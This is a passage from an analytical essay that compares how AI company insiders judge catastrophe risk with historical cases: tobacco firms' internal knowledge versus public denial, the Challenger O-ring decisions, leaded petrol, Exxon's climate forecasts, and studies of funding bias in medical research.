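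The clearest test would copy Jha and Shayo's experiment. When staff want to sell more shares than buyers will take, a company could decide by lottery who gets to sell, and an outside researcher could ask everyone in confidence, before the sale and a year later, how dangerous they think AI is. If the losers of the lottery, who still held their shares, grew more optimistic than the winners, the stake would be the cause. Finding no difference would be harder to interpret. The advisers in Chen and Gesche's study kept favouring the risky gamble after their bonus ended, and an employee who had defended her company for three years might likewise not change her mind after selling a fifth of her shares.

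## Tobacco companies: what they knew and what they said

An AI employee's decision to keep or sell shares reveals little about how dangerous she thinks the technology is. Her confidential messages to colleagues would reveal more, but AI companies keep most of their internal documents private. From 1994 onwards, leaks and lawsuits released millions of pages of internal papers from American cigarette companies, in which scientists, lawyers and managers discussed lung cancer. Historians can compare these papers with the companies' public statements and look for statements that were strategic.

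### Company papers and public statements, 1953 to 2006

Five studies published in 1950 found that smokers were far more likely than non-smokers to get lung cancer. In 1953 a team including Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham reported that tar from cigarette smoke caused tumours on the shaved backs of mice. The surgeon Alton Ochsner said this proved "beyond any doubt" that the tar contained something that produced cancer, according to Time's *Beyond Any Doubt*. Cigarette makers' share prices fell sharply.

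R.J. Reynolds, which made Camel cigarettes, already had a similar assessment from its own staff. *The history of the discovery of the cigarette–lung cancer link*, by the Stanford historian Robert Proctor, quotes a confidential survey of cancer research that Claude Teague wrote for the company's senior managers in 1953. Teague reported that smoking and lung cancer had risen together, which had raised the suspicion that tobacco was "an important etiologic factor", or cause. He added that clinical data were confirming the relationship and that animal experiments "would seem to indicate the presence of carcinogens". That summer American Tobacco paid for secret animal tests to find out whether the leaf or the paper was to blame. The company learned that it was the leaf and told only a few people.

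On 14 December 1953 the heads of the largest cigarette companies, except Liggett, met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to plan a response to the mouse experiments. They worked with the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton, whose staff interviewed company research directors in confidence that month. One director said it would be wonderful if his company were the first to make a "cancer-free cigarette". Another said it was fortunate for the industry that smoking was "a habit they can't break".

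The companies responded publicly with an advertisement called "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", which the Oregon Statesman (1954) and other newspapers printed on 4 January. Fourteen companies and trade associations sponsored it, and it ran in more than 400 newspapers with an estimated 43 million readers, according to *TIRC Announced*, a later account that draws on court papers. FRONTLINE's *A Frank Statement* reprints the text, in which the sponsors said that scientists did not regard the mouse experiments as conclusive and that there was no proof that smoking was a cause of lung cancer. They said they believed their products were "not injurious to health", and they promised to pay for research through a new Tobacco Industry Research Committee.

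The Frank Statement's claim that there was no proof that smoking caused lung cancer was arguable in 1954. The sponsors' stated belief that their products were not injurious to health is harder to reconcile with Teague's survey, since his employer, Reynolds, was one of the sponsors.

Company scientists grew more certain of the link with cancer over the next few years, but the companies did not publish their conclusions. In 1958 three scientists from British American Tobacco, which owned the American company Brown & Williamson, visited the United States and consulted dozens of experts inside and outside the industry. They reported that all but one of the experts believed a link had been proved. In 1961 Helmut Wakeham, research director at Philip Morris, wrote that there were carcinogens in "practically every class of compounds in cigarette smoke". A year later the Reynolds chemist Alan Rodgman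 described the evidence for the link as "overwhelming" and the evidence against it as "scant".

On 17 July 1963 Addison Yeaman, Brown & Williamson's chief lawyer, wrote a memo to prepare for a report on smoking from the Surgeon General, the US government's leading public health doctor. He wrote that "nicotine is addictive" and that the company was therefore "in the business of selling nicotine". He hoped research would clear smoke of causing cancer but thought the odds were "greatly against success". FRONTLINE's *Addison Yeaman Memo* contains long extracts.

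FRONTLINE's commentary also treats the memo as an admission that cigarettes cause lung cancer, which goes too far. Yeaman listed lung cancer, heart disease and emphysema as charges he assumed the Surgeon General's committee would make, and wrote that the industry challenged them. He did not qualify his remark about nicotine in this way, and it went further than the Surgeon General's report, which called smoking a habit rather than an addiction. The government did not call smoking addictive until 1988.

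The Surgeon General's report, released in January 1964, concluded that smoking caused lung cancer in men and that its effect "far outweighs all other factors", as quoted in the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *Blowing Smoke*. Five years later, a Brown & Williamson memo on advertising included the phrase "Doubt is our product". According to SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal*, the memo's author, whom nobody has identified for certain, wrote that doubt was the best way to compete with the "body of fact" in the public's mind.

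In 1994 the heads of the seven largest tobacco companies testified to Congress under oath. Representative Ron Wyden asked them about addiction, and *Tobacco Under Oath*, from the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, prints their answers. Thomas Sandefur of Brown & Williamson said, "I believe that nicotine is not addictive." A lawyer for his company had written in 1963 that nicotine is addictive. Within a month of the testimony, someone sent the University of California, San Francisco, several thousand pages of the company's papers that a paralegal had copied.

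The federal government later sued the industry under a law against racketeering. In August 2006, Judge Gladys Kessler ruled in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* that the companies had "Falsely Denied, Distorted and Minimized" the harms of smoking for decades. She upheld most of the government's fraud allegations in an opinion with over 4,000 findings of fact, according to Public Citizen's *Read a federal judge's opinion in the government's RICO litigation*.

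Philip Morris said the ruling had no basis in the law or the evidence. The Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy* reported that the penalties were minor because an earlier appeal ruling had limited what Kessler could impose. She ordered the companies to stop using labels such as "light" and to publish corrections, according to UPI (2006). Appeals delayed the corrections until 2017, 63 years after the Frank Statement, according to the American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry*.

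### How the campaign produced doubt

John Hill, the head of Hill & Knowlton, advised the companies against simply attacking researchers or promising that cigarettes were safe. He also distrusted advertising, because people know that advertisers are self-interested. According to the historian Allan Brandt's *How a PR Firm Helped Establish America's Cigarette Century*, Hill wanted to use science's reputation for being free of self-interest. His staff looked for scientists who already doubted the link between smoking and cancer, criticised statistical methods or had their own theory of its cause.

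The companies then paid for research through their new committee, much of it on subjects other than smoking. This research could help them even if it was accurate. Air pollution can cause lung cancer, for example, so an honest scientist could take the industry's money and report a true result. That result would not weaken the evidence against smoking, but newspaper readers who kept hearing about other causes might well decide that the link between smoking and cancer was still in doubt.

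A 1962 Hill & Knowlton script lists several of these explanations, including viruses, an ageing population, better diagnosis and air pollution, and adds that none of them necessarily "holds the final answer". David Lipsky quotes the script in his notes to *The Parrot and the Igloo*, a book on climate denial. The campaign only needed there to be several explanations, so nobody had to defend any particular one.

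The companies also demanded proof that no one could supply, which in Gilovich's terms meant asking "Must I believe it?" Researchers can't order people to smoke for thirty years, so they had to rely on statistics, on animals and on cells from smokers' lungs. The industry could object to each kind of evidence, for example because statistics don't prove causation and mice differ from people. Clarence Little, who directed the committee's science, repeated "not proven" so often that Yeaman complained about it in his memo. Charles Cameron of the American Cancer Society pointed out the double standard in 1956, remarking that nobody would have objected to banning spinach on the same evidence.

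Genuine dissent made it easier for tobacco companies to present scientists as divided. Time reported that Wilhelm Hueper of the government's National Cancer Institute told public health engineers that smoking did not cause "the great majority of lung cancer", which he blamed largely on industrial chemicals and engine fumes. The industry could make such dissenters seem more numerous than they were and pay others to join them. In *Inventing Conflicts of Interest* (2012), Brandt argues that the industry's programme depended on creating conflicts of interest among academic scientists.

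The public remained doubtful. In 1954, 41 per cent of Americans told Gallup that smoking was a cause of lung cancer. In 1960 only a third of American doctors called it a major cause, two years after the British visitors had found near-unanimity among the experts they met. The campaign may explain only part of this, because 43 per cent of doctors smoked regularly and had their own reasons to hope that cigarettes were harmless.

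One test by the industry better isolates the effect of its message. In 1973 its lobbying group, the Tobacco Institute, paid researchers to question people before and after they watched a film that challenged the Surgeon General's conclusions. The share who agreed that smoking causes lung cancer fell from 74.9 to 57.1 per cent. The second round of questions came right after the film, so the test did not measure how long the effect lasted.

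The companies spent heavily on persuading smokers that the danger was uncertain, but their defence in court conflicted with this message. Yeaman noted that, with one exception, they had won the cases that reached judgment by arguing that smokers knew the risk and accepted it. Decades later their lawyers were still using a version of the argument, which Proctor summed up in Medical Xpress' *Tobacco companies obstructed science, history professor says* (2007) as "everyone knew but no one had proof".

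### What scientists, lawyers and executives believed

The scientists' private views are the clearest part of the record. Teague, Wakeham, Rodgman and nearly everyone the British visitors met accepted the link between smoking and cancer, or the evidence for it, earlier than most doctors, who had no shares in tobacco. The companies needed these scientists to keep quiet, but contrary to Sinclair's line, their pay did not stop them from understanding the evidence. They had read the studies closely, and the evidence was plain enough to leave little room for wishful thinking, which fits Kunda's account.

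Some scientists may still have been too hopeful about solving the problem. The research director who dreamed of a cancer-free cigarette accepted that smoking was dangerous but expected chemists to remove the danger. This optimism let the director keep working for the company.

Lawyers worried about what a court could later prove the company had known. A review of *The Cigarette Papers*, a book about the Brown & Williamson documents, argues that after 1964 the companies cared most about avoiding the appearance of "actual knowledge". *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995) examines how lawyers also helped choose which outside research the industry funded. One trade article, reprinted in the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *Smoking and health a potpourri of industry thought* (2025), called attorneys "the final censor on industry efforts". Staff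 who know lawyers will read their reports learn not to write down what they think, so the surviving papers may understate how much people knew.

Yeaman, a lawyer, proposed that the companies print a warning on every packet and stop saying "not proven", though he expected his colleagues to be furious. Part of his reasoning was legal, since a smoker who had read a warning would find it harder to sue. The industry did not adopt the idea voluntarily.

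It is hardest to tell what the executives believed. They had access to their scientists' conclusions but may not have accepted them. Some internal papers read as if their writers thought the industry was right. The 1969 memo that named doubt as the product also called for putting across "the real facts about smoking and health", and another plan from that year aimed to remove the "false conviction" that cigarettes cause lung cancer. The writers may have been sincere, as experiments on taking sides would suggest, or they may have written with their superiors or a court in mind. The seven executives who testified to Congress said "I believe", so their statements were false only if they privately thought otherwise. Prosecutors charged none of them with perjury.

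Hill's behaviour is better evidence of what he believed than his words are. He gave up cigarettes for his health in the early 1940s, more than ten years before he took the tobacco companies as clients. He may have been worried about a cough rather than cancer, but he evidently did not think smoking was harmless to him.

Proctor and Kessler differ on how long there was room for honest doubt. Proctor says that insiders "clearly knew" by the mid-1950s and that scientists had settled the question by the end of the decade. Kessler found that there was no scientific consensus until the Surgeon General's report in 1964, but that the companies were already denying a link which "Their Internal Documents Recognized". On her account, an executive in 1955 could honestly have said that the question was unsettled, but could not honestly have implied that his own staff saw little to worry about.

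Both the witnesses and the documents may give a slanted picture. Proctor has testified against tobacco companies, Brandt testified for the government in Kessler's case, and the industry paid its own historians. Lawyers also searched the archives for damaging papers, so a 1956 memo expressing sincere doubt was unlikely to become famous. But the lawyers did not invent the most damaging papers, which show the same pattern over decades.

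The evidence suggests that company scientists mostly knew and kept quiet, and that executives could have talked themselves into doubt during the 1950s. After 1964 such self-deception becomes much less plausible, at least about lung cancer. By then each year of denial had also made it more expensive to admit the truth, because an admission would have helped every smoker who sued. This resembles the gradual slide into concealment that Moore and colleagues described among auditors.

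### The comparison with AI companies

*Social Studies of Science and denialism* cites writers who say other industries later copied the tobacco campaign. One argument for extending the comparison to AI is financial. Proctor estimates that cigarette makers earn about $10,000 for every customer their product kills, and they kept selling. Staff at frontier AI companies have more at stake personally than most tobacco employees did. AI companies may also gain from uncertainty as tobacco companies did. A company that says nobody has proved advanced AI dangerous puts the burden of proof on its critics and can keep working while they look for evidence. Proof is even harder to provide for AI than it was for tobacco, because only a catastrophe would convince everyone that one was possible.

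AI companies decide how much to publish about their newest systems, much as American Tobacco decided who saw its animal tests. The sponsors of the Frank Statement also promised to look after the public's health and pay for research. An AI company that promises safeguards and employs safety researchers may be entirely sincere, but the tobacco case shows that outsiders can't treat the promise as evidence of that.

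The most important difference between tobacco and AI is that scientists had already measured the harm of smoking. Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill followed about 40,000 British doctors from the early 1950s. Among the men, lung cancer killed 7 in every 100,000 non-smokers a year, compared with 166 in every 100,000 who smoked more than 25 cigarettes a day. Nobody has comparable figures for AI catastrophe, and informed people with nothing to gain disagree widely about the odds. An AI executive who dismisses the danger today is disputing a forecast, so there is far more room for honest disagreement, and for motivated reasoning, than there was for a tobacco executive in 1970.

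AI executives have also publicly warned of the danger. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and Anthropic gave investors a similar warning in its share filing. No sponsor of the Frank Statement said anything like that about cigarettes. Liggett did not break with the other companies until 1997, according to CancerNetwork's *Big Tobacco Conspired to Lie About Smoking Risks*.

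AI executives also cannot avoid the danger as Hill could by giving up cigarettes. This makes it less likely that they are cynically hiding a danger they believe to be large and imminent. It may also make them more tempted to believe the danger is small or distant, since they have no other way to escape the fear.

Yeaman's memo weakens the argument from public warnings, though. He wanted a warning because it would protect the company, and he saw that it would also allow more aggressive advertising. Anthropic had a similar legal reason to list its risks, since investors can sue a company that hides them. A company that warns the public isn't flatly denying the danger, as tobacco companies did, but it may still not have disclosed how large its staff think the danger is. An executive could publicly describe the risk as serious but manageable while privately putting the chance of catastrophe at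 30 per cent. The Anthropic group-chat messages about Coxon's warning hint at such a gap, but there are too few of them to establish one.

In 1963 an outsider could read the Frank Statement but not Yeaman's memo, so the lack of a public memo like Yeaman's from an AI company in 2026 is little evidence either way. If lawsuits ever open the AI companies' files, the comparison with tobacco would be stronger if the files contained private estimates of the risk of catastrophe far above the public ones, or requests from lawyers that researchers leave alarming test results out of their reports. If the private estimates matched the public ones, the optimists could still be wrong, but they would not have been deceiving anyone.

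## Space Shuttle, leaded petrol and oil: three other records of risk judgment

Tobacco companies denied a danger that most of their own scientists had recognised. Records from other industries show different gaps between what insiders believed and what they told the public. Before the 1986 Space Shuttle accident, the engineers closest to the fault had largely persuaded themselves that it was an acceptable risk. The makers of leaded petrol knew that their additive killed factory workers, and they paid for most of the research into whether it harmed anyone else. Exxon's scientists forecast global warming accurately, while its chief executives told the public that such forecasts were worthless.

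### The Space Shuttle

On 28 January 1986 the shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people aboard. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed to stop hot gas from escaping through a joint in one of its two booster rockets. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident, and wrote his own appendix to its report.

Feynman found in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that NASA staff's estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight ranged from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher estimates and managers the lower ones. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

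He found a similar spread for the main engines. An independent engineer advising NASA put the chance of failure at 1 or 2 in 100. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center put it at 1 in 300, engineers at the manufacturer, Rocketdyne, at 1 in 10,000, and NASA's managers at 1 in 100,000. The outsider's estimate was the highest, as one would expect if having a stake makes people optimistic. But these were rough estimates from a few people, and Marshall's engineers also depended on the shuttle for their work.

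Of nearly 2,900 earlier rockets, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought that careful work might bring the failure rate slightly below 1 in 100. NASA officials objected that those rockets carried no crew, and that for a crewed vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

In 1986 the shuttle's record could not show whether the engineers or the managers were right about the risk. The shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew, which had a 79 per cent chance of happening if the engineers were right and almost 100 per cent if the managers were. By its retirement in 2011 it had flown 135 missions and lost two. The chance of at least two losses was about 39 per cent on the engineers' figure and about one in a million on the managers'.

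There had also been warning signs in the boosters, which NASA recovered after each flight. On several flights, hot gas had eroded the O-rings, which the designers had never intended. On one, the erosion reached a third of the ring's radius. A test had shown that a ring failed only when cut a full radius deep, so officials claimed a "safety factor of three". Feynman replied that if a beam in a new bridge cracked a third of the way through under its expected load, the remaining two-thirds would not be a safety margin.

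He offered two explanations for the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000. They may have deliberately exaggerated the shuttle's safety to keep government money coming, or they may have believed the figure, in which case they had barely been talking to their engineers.

### Drift or pressure

The sociologist Diane Vaughan initially suspected something like the first explanation. After reading the commission's report, she told Columbia Magazine (*How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*), it looked to her as though "amoral, calculating managers" had ignored the danger. She then studied the archive of more than 200,000 NASA and contractor documents. In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998), she concluded that the disaster came from "mistake, not misconduct", because the managers had followed NASA's rules.

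In her account, engineers first treated each damaged booster as a new risk. They looked for the cause, usually found something peculiar to that flight, fixed it and calculated that the rings could tolerate that much erosion. Most of the following flights came back undamaged. When erosion appeared again, the team compared it with what they had already accepted, so the acceptable amount grew a little at a time. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. It resembles the gradual slide that Moore and colleagues described among auditors, except that nobody at NASA needed to hide anything.

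The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, advised against launching below 53°F (12°C), and the forecast was much colder. Thirty-four people in Utah, Alabama and Florida discussed the advice by telephone. Thiokol's engineers had prepared their charts in a hurry, and NASA managers found errors in them and harshly criticized the analysis. Thiokol's managers then muted the line, overruled their engineers and recommended launching. People at the other sites did not know that the engineers still objected.

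Vaughan found that all but one of those engineers ended the call expecting more damage to the boosters, but not a catastrophe. The exception kept quiet because he thought it was not his place to speak. After the accident, two of the commission's investigators, neither of them an engineer, compared temperature with booster damage for every launch and found a clear link. Thiokol and NASA had the data, but nobody had made the comparison.

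Other accounts put more weight on money and deadlines. NASA had persuaded Congress to pay for the shuttle by promising frequent flights that would earn money from satellite companies, so every delay weakened the case for its budget. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident concluded that NASA had played down the worsening joint problem in management briefings, which sounds more deliberate than drift. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the commission's view that managers knew or should have known about the hazard has dominated discussion since. But the commission also found that the officials who finally approved the launch had not heard about the recent O-ring problems, so they could hardly have weighed them against the schedule.

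Vaughan argues that the pressure affected engineers and managers alike at "a prerational level", so that stopping flights for long tests never seemed a serious option. Her case is strongest for the booster team, whose daily records she read, and weaker for the senior managers who gave the 1 in 100,000 figure. Following the rules also does not show that someone judged the evidence fairly, because a person who wants a launch can obey every rule and still read ambiguous data optimistically.

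Feynman found one group at NASA whose standards had not slipped. A separate team tested the shuttle's flight software as if it were a customer looking for faults, and treated any error it found as serious. The programmers worked under the same budget and schedule as the booster engineers. Kunda's account of motivated reasoning would predict more wishful thinking about a damaged booster ring, because engineers can argue for years about what the damage means, whereas a software error either shows up in a test or doesn't.

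NASA's staff owned no shares in the shuttle, but they could still grow too confident because their programme had to keep flying and had not yet killed anyone. Staff at a frontier AI company who find alarming behaviour in a test, fix that instance and release the model would face the same temptation even if the company paid no one in equity.

### Leaded petrol

In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, discovered that tetraethyl lead stopped car engines from knocking. Doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous. By January 1923 Midgley was ill, and he wrote that working with the compound had affected his lungs and that he needed fresh air. He went to Florida to recover, and the first leaded petrol went on sale in Ohio that February.

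Making the additive was far more dangerous than buying the petrol. In October 1924, exposure to it at Standard Oil's plant in Bayway, New Jersey, killed five workers, some of whom hallucinated before they died, and made about 35 others ill. The additive had already killed workers at a General Motors site in Dayton and a DuPont plant in New Jersey. At a press conference that month, Midgley washed his hands in the liquid, breathed its vapour for about a minute and told reporters he could do this every day without harm.

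He knew the compound was dangerous, because it had made him ill less than two years earlier. He may still have believed that brief exposure was safe, and taking the risk himself suggests he was at least partly sincere. But reporters could not tell from one healthy man how years of exhaust would affect people living beside a busy road.

According to David Rosner and Gerald Markowitz's 1985 history of the controversy, the Surgeon General called a conference in May 1925, and the makers of leaded petrol suspended sales. His committee examined 252 drivers and garage workers and reported in January 1926 that there were no good grounds for a ban. It also warned that longer exposure might cause less obvious disease, and asked the government to keep studying the health effects. Sales resumed, but the industry did most of the research for the next forty years.

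Robert Kehoe, a doctor at the University of Cincinnati, led that work. He was also medical director of the Ethyl Corporation, which sold the additive, and Ethyl, General Motors and DuPont paid for his laboratory. Kehoe argued that people had always absorbed some lead, that healthy bodies excreted it, and that poisoning began only above about 80 micrograms of lead per 100 millilitres of blood. He supported the first claim by finding lead in Mexican villagers who lived far from industry. Critics later pointed out that the villagers ate from lead-glazed pottery.

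In 1998 the geochemist Jerome Nriagu summed up Kehoe's standard of proof as "show me the data". Under that standard, leaded petrol stayed on sale until critics could demonstrate harm to the public. They would have needed long, expensive studies of people with ordinary exposure, and Kehoe's laboratory was almost the only one doing such research. The industry therefore set a high standard of proof and funded most of the research that could have met it.

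Kehoe's case differs from the tobacco companies' because he doesn't seem to have hidden a private conclusion that car exhaust was poisoning the public. He measured lead carefully, published his results and defended them for decades, and he may have fully believed them. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson, who had learned to measure tiny amounts of lead while working out the age of the Earth, argued that Americans carried about 100 times the natural amount. The United States began removing lead from petrol in the 1970s. Average blood lead fell by 37 per cent between 1976 and 1980 as sales of the additive dropped, which means that much of the lead in people's blood had come from cars.

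### Exxon's forecasts

The oil company Exxon started studying carbon dioxide and climate in the late 1970s. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes compared the company's warming forecasts with what then happened. They examined 32 internal documents and 72 published papers from Exxon and, after its 1999 merger with Mobil, ExxonMobil. Twelve of these contained a total of 16 usable forecasts, made between 1977 and 2003.

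A forecast passed the researchers' test if uncertainties in the predicted and observed warming could explain the difference between them. Ten of the 16 forecasts passed on warming over time, and 12 passed when the researchers also allowed for emissions having grown faster or slower than the forecast assumed. Depending on how the researchers counted, 63 to 83 per cent were accurate. On average the forecasts predicted 0.20°C of warming per decade, compared with 0.19°C for 18 forecasts by university and government scientists. Company scientists also expected human-caused warming to become detectable around 2000, and the United Nations' climate panel announced in 1995 that it had detected a human influence.

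ExxonMobil's leaders disparaged climate models in public. In 1999 the chief executive, Lee Raymond, said that climate projections rested on "completely unproven climate models, or, more often, sheer speculation". His successor, Rex Tillerson, called the models "not competent" in 2013. An internal memo from 1988 had recommended emphasising the uncertainty in the science. Yet the company's own forecasts were about as uncertain as those of outside scientists, and all of them ruled out the possibility that humans were causing no warming.

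The company's spokesman, Todd Spitler, said that people who claim "Exxon knew" are wrong. According to Scientific American, the company argued that its scientists had only kept pace with evolving research, and Spitler pointed to more than 50 peer-reviewed publications. Common Dreams reported that he also accused critics of presenting "well-intended, internal policy debates" as a disinformation campaign. The publications weaken any claim that Exxon hid its science, since five of the twelve documents with forecasts were published papers. But the argument that its scientists only kept pace is largely consistent with the study, which found that Exxon knew about as much as everyone else. That argument doesn't explain why the chief executives belittled methods that their own scientists were using successfully.

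*Exxon accurately predicted global warming from 1970s* notes that ExxonMobil won a climate lawsuit in New York in 2019. The case concerned what the company told investors about how it allowed for future carbon costs, so the verdict did not settle what it knew about the climate.

The researchers had interests too. Two of them had given expert advice in some of the lawsuits against oil companies and supported campaigns urging investors to sell oil shares, and the Rockefeller Family Fund helped pay for Supran and colleagues' work. These interests are a reason to check their choice of documents and tests, which anyone can do because the internal documents and temperature records are public.

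The study does not show what Raymond believed. A 1982 briefing with one of the better forecasts circulated widely among Exxon's managers, but he was speaking 17 years later and may have discounted the company's own scientists. Honest doubt became harder to sustain as outside evidence grew, but in 2005 Raymond still told a television interviewer that the science could not determine whether people were causing the warming.

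### Five industries compared

The table adds tobacco, and the mortgage managers who bought homes for themselves shortly before the crash.

| Case | What insiders knew | What they said | Where the pressure came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space Shuttle | Engineers knew the O-rings were eroding, but most did not expect a disaster | Managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000 | Flight schedule and government funding |
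| Leaded petrol | The additive had killed factory workers; the harm from exhaust was unproven | The public was safe unless someone showed otherwise | Sales, and industry money for the main laboratory |
| Oil | Company scientists forecast warming about as well as anyone | Climate models were unproven | The value of the company's main product |
| Tobacco | Company scientists mostly accepted the link with cancer by about 1960 | Nobody had proved it | Sales, and later the fear of lawsuits |
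| Mortgage securities | Managers apparently did not foresee the crash | Housing was a sound investment | Rising pay, and colleagues who shared their confidence |

Insiders most clearly knew better about tobacco and oil, where scientists could already measure the harm or forecast it with tested methods. In the cases where insiders seem to have been sincere, the disaster had not yet happened and people could still argue about its probability. AI catastrophe is closer to the second group, so if AI optimists are wrong, the comparison better supports the idea that they are fooling themselves than that they are lying.

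### Industries that turned out to be right

All five assurances in the table proved false, but this is weak evidence of how often industries are wrong. Suppose 100 industries tell the public not to worry about a suspected danger, and 10 are mistaken. If historians write books about eight of those 10 and two of the other 90, then 80% of the industries in the books will have been wrong, compared with 10% of all the industries. The available internal documents are skewed in the same way. The tobacco papers became public through lawsuits and NASA's through a disaster, but a company whose product proves harmless rarely has to publish its memos.

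The industry was right about saccharin, an artificial sweetener. In 1977 a Canadian study found bladder tumours in rats that ate very large amounts of it, and the American food regulator proposed a ban. The Calorie Control Council, which represented makers of diet food and drink, ran advertisements ridiculing the idea that the rat study proved anything about people. Congress blocked the ban but required a cancer warning on packets. Researchers later found that high doses irritate the bladder in rats through a process that does not occur in people. In 2000 the government took saccharin off its list of suspected carcinogens, and Congress dropped the warning.

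The sweetener makers had a financial stake, and they objected to the rat study in much the same way as the tobacco companies had objected to the mouse experiments. Anyone who judged both industries by their motives would have disbelieved both. Studies of people distinguished the two cases. By 1953 several had already linked smoking with lung cancer, so the mouse experiments only confirmed what the statistics suggested, but studies of people who used saccharin found no clear increase in bladder cancer.

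Sometimes the person raising the alarm has the conflict of interest. In 1998 the British doctor Andrew Wakefield suggested a link between autism and the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella, based on a study of 12 children. The vaccine's makers said it was safe, and a Danish study of more than 500,000 children later found that autism was no more common among those who had received the vaccine. The journalist Brian Deer revealed that lawyers preparing a case against the manufacturers had paid Wakefield more than £400,000.

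A list of false alarms can be misleading too, because some harms take decades to measure. In 1950 a historian could reasonably have included leaded petrol, since the Surgeon General's committee had found no grounds for a ban and nobody had yet shown that exhaust was raising lead levels in people's blood.

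## Research conclusions compared by who paid

Historians mostly write about industries whose assurances proved false, so case studies can't show how often money biases research. Medical researchers avoid this problem by picking one question, such as whether a drug works, and collecting every study of it they can find, whatever the answer. They record who paid for each study, then compare the conclusions of industry-funded studies with those of the rest. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, researchers have published hundreds of these comparisons since the mid-1990s. The method suits medicine because most reports of drug trials name their funders, and trials in one field are often similar enough to combine.

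### Reviews of passive smoking

In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero of the University of California applied the method to review articles, which summarise other people's research, on whether passive smoking is harmful. Of the 106 reviews they found from 1980 to 1995, 39 (37 per cent) concluded that it was not. Authors with ties to the tobacco industry wrote 31 of the reviews, and 29 of those (94 per cent) reached that conclusion, compared with 10 of the 75 (13 per cent) by other authors.

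Barnes and Bero reported an odds ratio of 88. BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* described this as "88 times more likely", a common misreading. The odds of finding no harm were 29 to 2 for industry-linked authors and 10 to 65 for other authors. That is a ratio of about 94, which fell to 88 after Barnes and Bero adjusted for other differences between the articles. Industry-linked authors found no harm about seven times as often as other authors. Because industry-linked authors wrote so few reviews that found harm, the true odds ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 16 to 477, but even 16 would be very large.

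Bero, in *Tobacco industry manipulation of research*, reported that only an author's ties to the tobacco industry predicted a review's conclusion. The review's quality, its topic and whether it was peer reviewed did not. Three quarters of the reviews disclosed no source of funding, so most readers could not have allowed for those ties.

We can't tell from these figures whether the industry had persuaded its authors, paid them to say something they doubted, or found people who already agreed with it. Drafts survive in one case, a review of the possible causes of sudden infant death that Philip Morris commissioned from a consultant, Frank Sullivan, in 1997. According to *Changing conclusions on secondhand smoke in a sudden infant death syndrome review* (2005), Sullivan and his co-author first concluded that exposure to smoke after birth was an independent risk factor. After Sullivan received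 comments from the company's scientific executives and met them, he described the effect of smoke after birth as "less well established" in the published version. He acknowledged the company's funding but not its executives' contribution to the text. By 2004 other medical papers had cited the review at least 19 times.

The executives clearly changed what Sullivan wrote. They may have convinced him, but the drafts don't show whether they did.

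### Drug trials

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review by Andreas Lundh, Bero and others for Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, has a much larger sample. Its latest version, from 2017, combines 75 papers that together compared more than 8,000 trials. Manufacturer-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to find that the manufacturer's product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If half of independent studies favoured a drug, about 64 per cent of sponsored studies would report good results and 67 per cent would draw favourable conclusions.

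The reviewers rated the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. Sponsored studies did as well as the others on standard checks, such as whether researchers assigned patients to treatments at random, and were better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment. The reviewers therefore blamed biases that the standard checks miss.

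Sponsored authors' conclusions also matched their own results only 0.83 times as often as independent authors' conclusions did. If independent authors' conclusions matched their results in 90 studies out of 100, sponsored authors' would match in about 75. This finding comes closest to showing that funding affects how researchers interpret evidence, because it compares their conclusions with their own data. But it rests on only six papers, and authors who overstate their results may do so knowingly.

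There is far less evidence on harm. Only four of the papers compared how often sponsored and independent studies reported harm, and the results were compatible with sponsored studies reporting it much less often or much more often. A comparison of AI research would mainly be about harm, so the figures for whether drugs work are an uncertain guide to it.

Funding made far less difference in drug research than in reviews of passive smoking, where the ratio was about seven. The more likely reason is that passive smoking really was harmful, while many of the drugs worked, so an honest scientist could often reach a conclusion that suited a drug company, but few could have reached one that suited Philip Morris. Part of the reason may also be that someone reviewing a whole literature has more freedom to choose what to emphasise than someone reporting a trial. But doctors who write guidelines and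 opinion pieces have that freedom too, and their conclusions show no larger gap than those of drug trials. Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues (2020), in *Association between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations in clinical guidelines*, pooled 21 studies of such documents and found that authors with financial conflicts were 1.26 times as likely to recommend a product as those without. They warned that other differences between the two groups might explain some of this.

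*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 trials with industry funding. The results favoured the sponsor in 92 per cent of the trials funded only by industry and 80 per cent of those funded partly by industry. The sample exaggerates how often industry-funded trials succeed, because doctors are more likely to cite a trial of a treatment that works.

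### Gaps that appear without anyone changing their mind

A gap between sponsored and independent research does not show that money changed anyone's beliefs. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists ways the Cochrane reviewers suggested sponsorship could affect conclusions, from how a sponsor frames the question to how researchers write up the answer. Several of these can happen without any scientist being dishonest or self-deceived.

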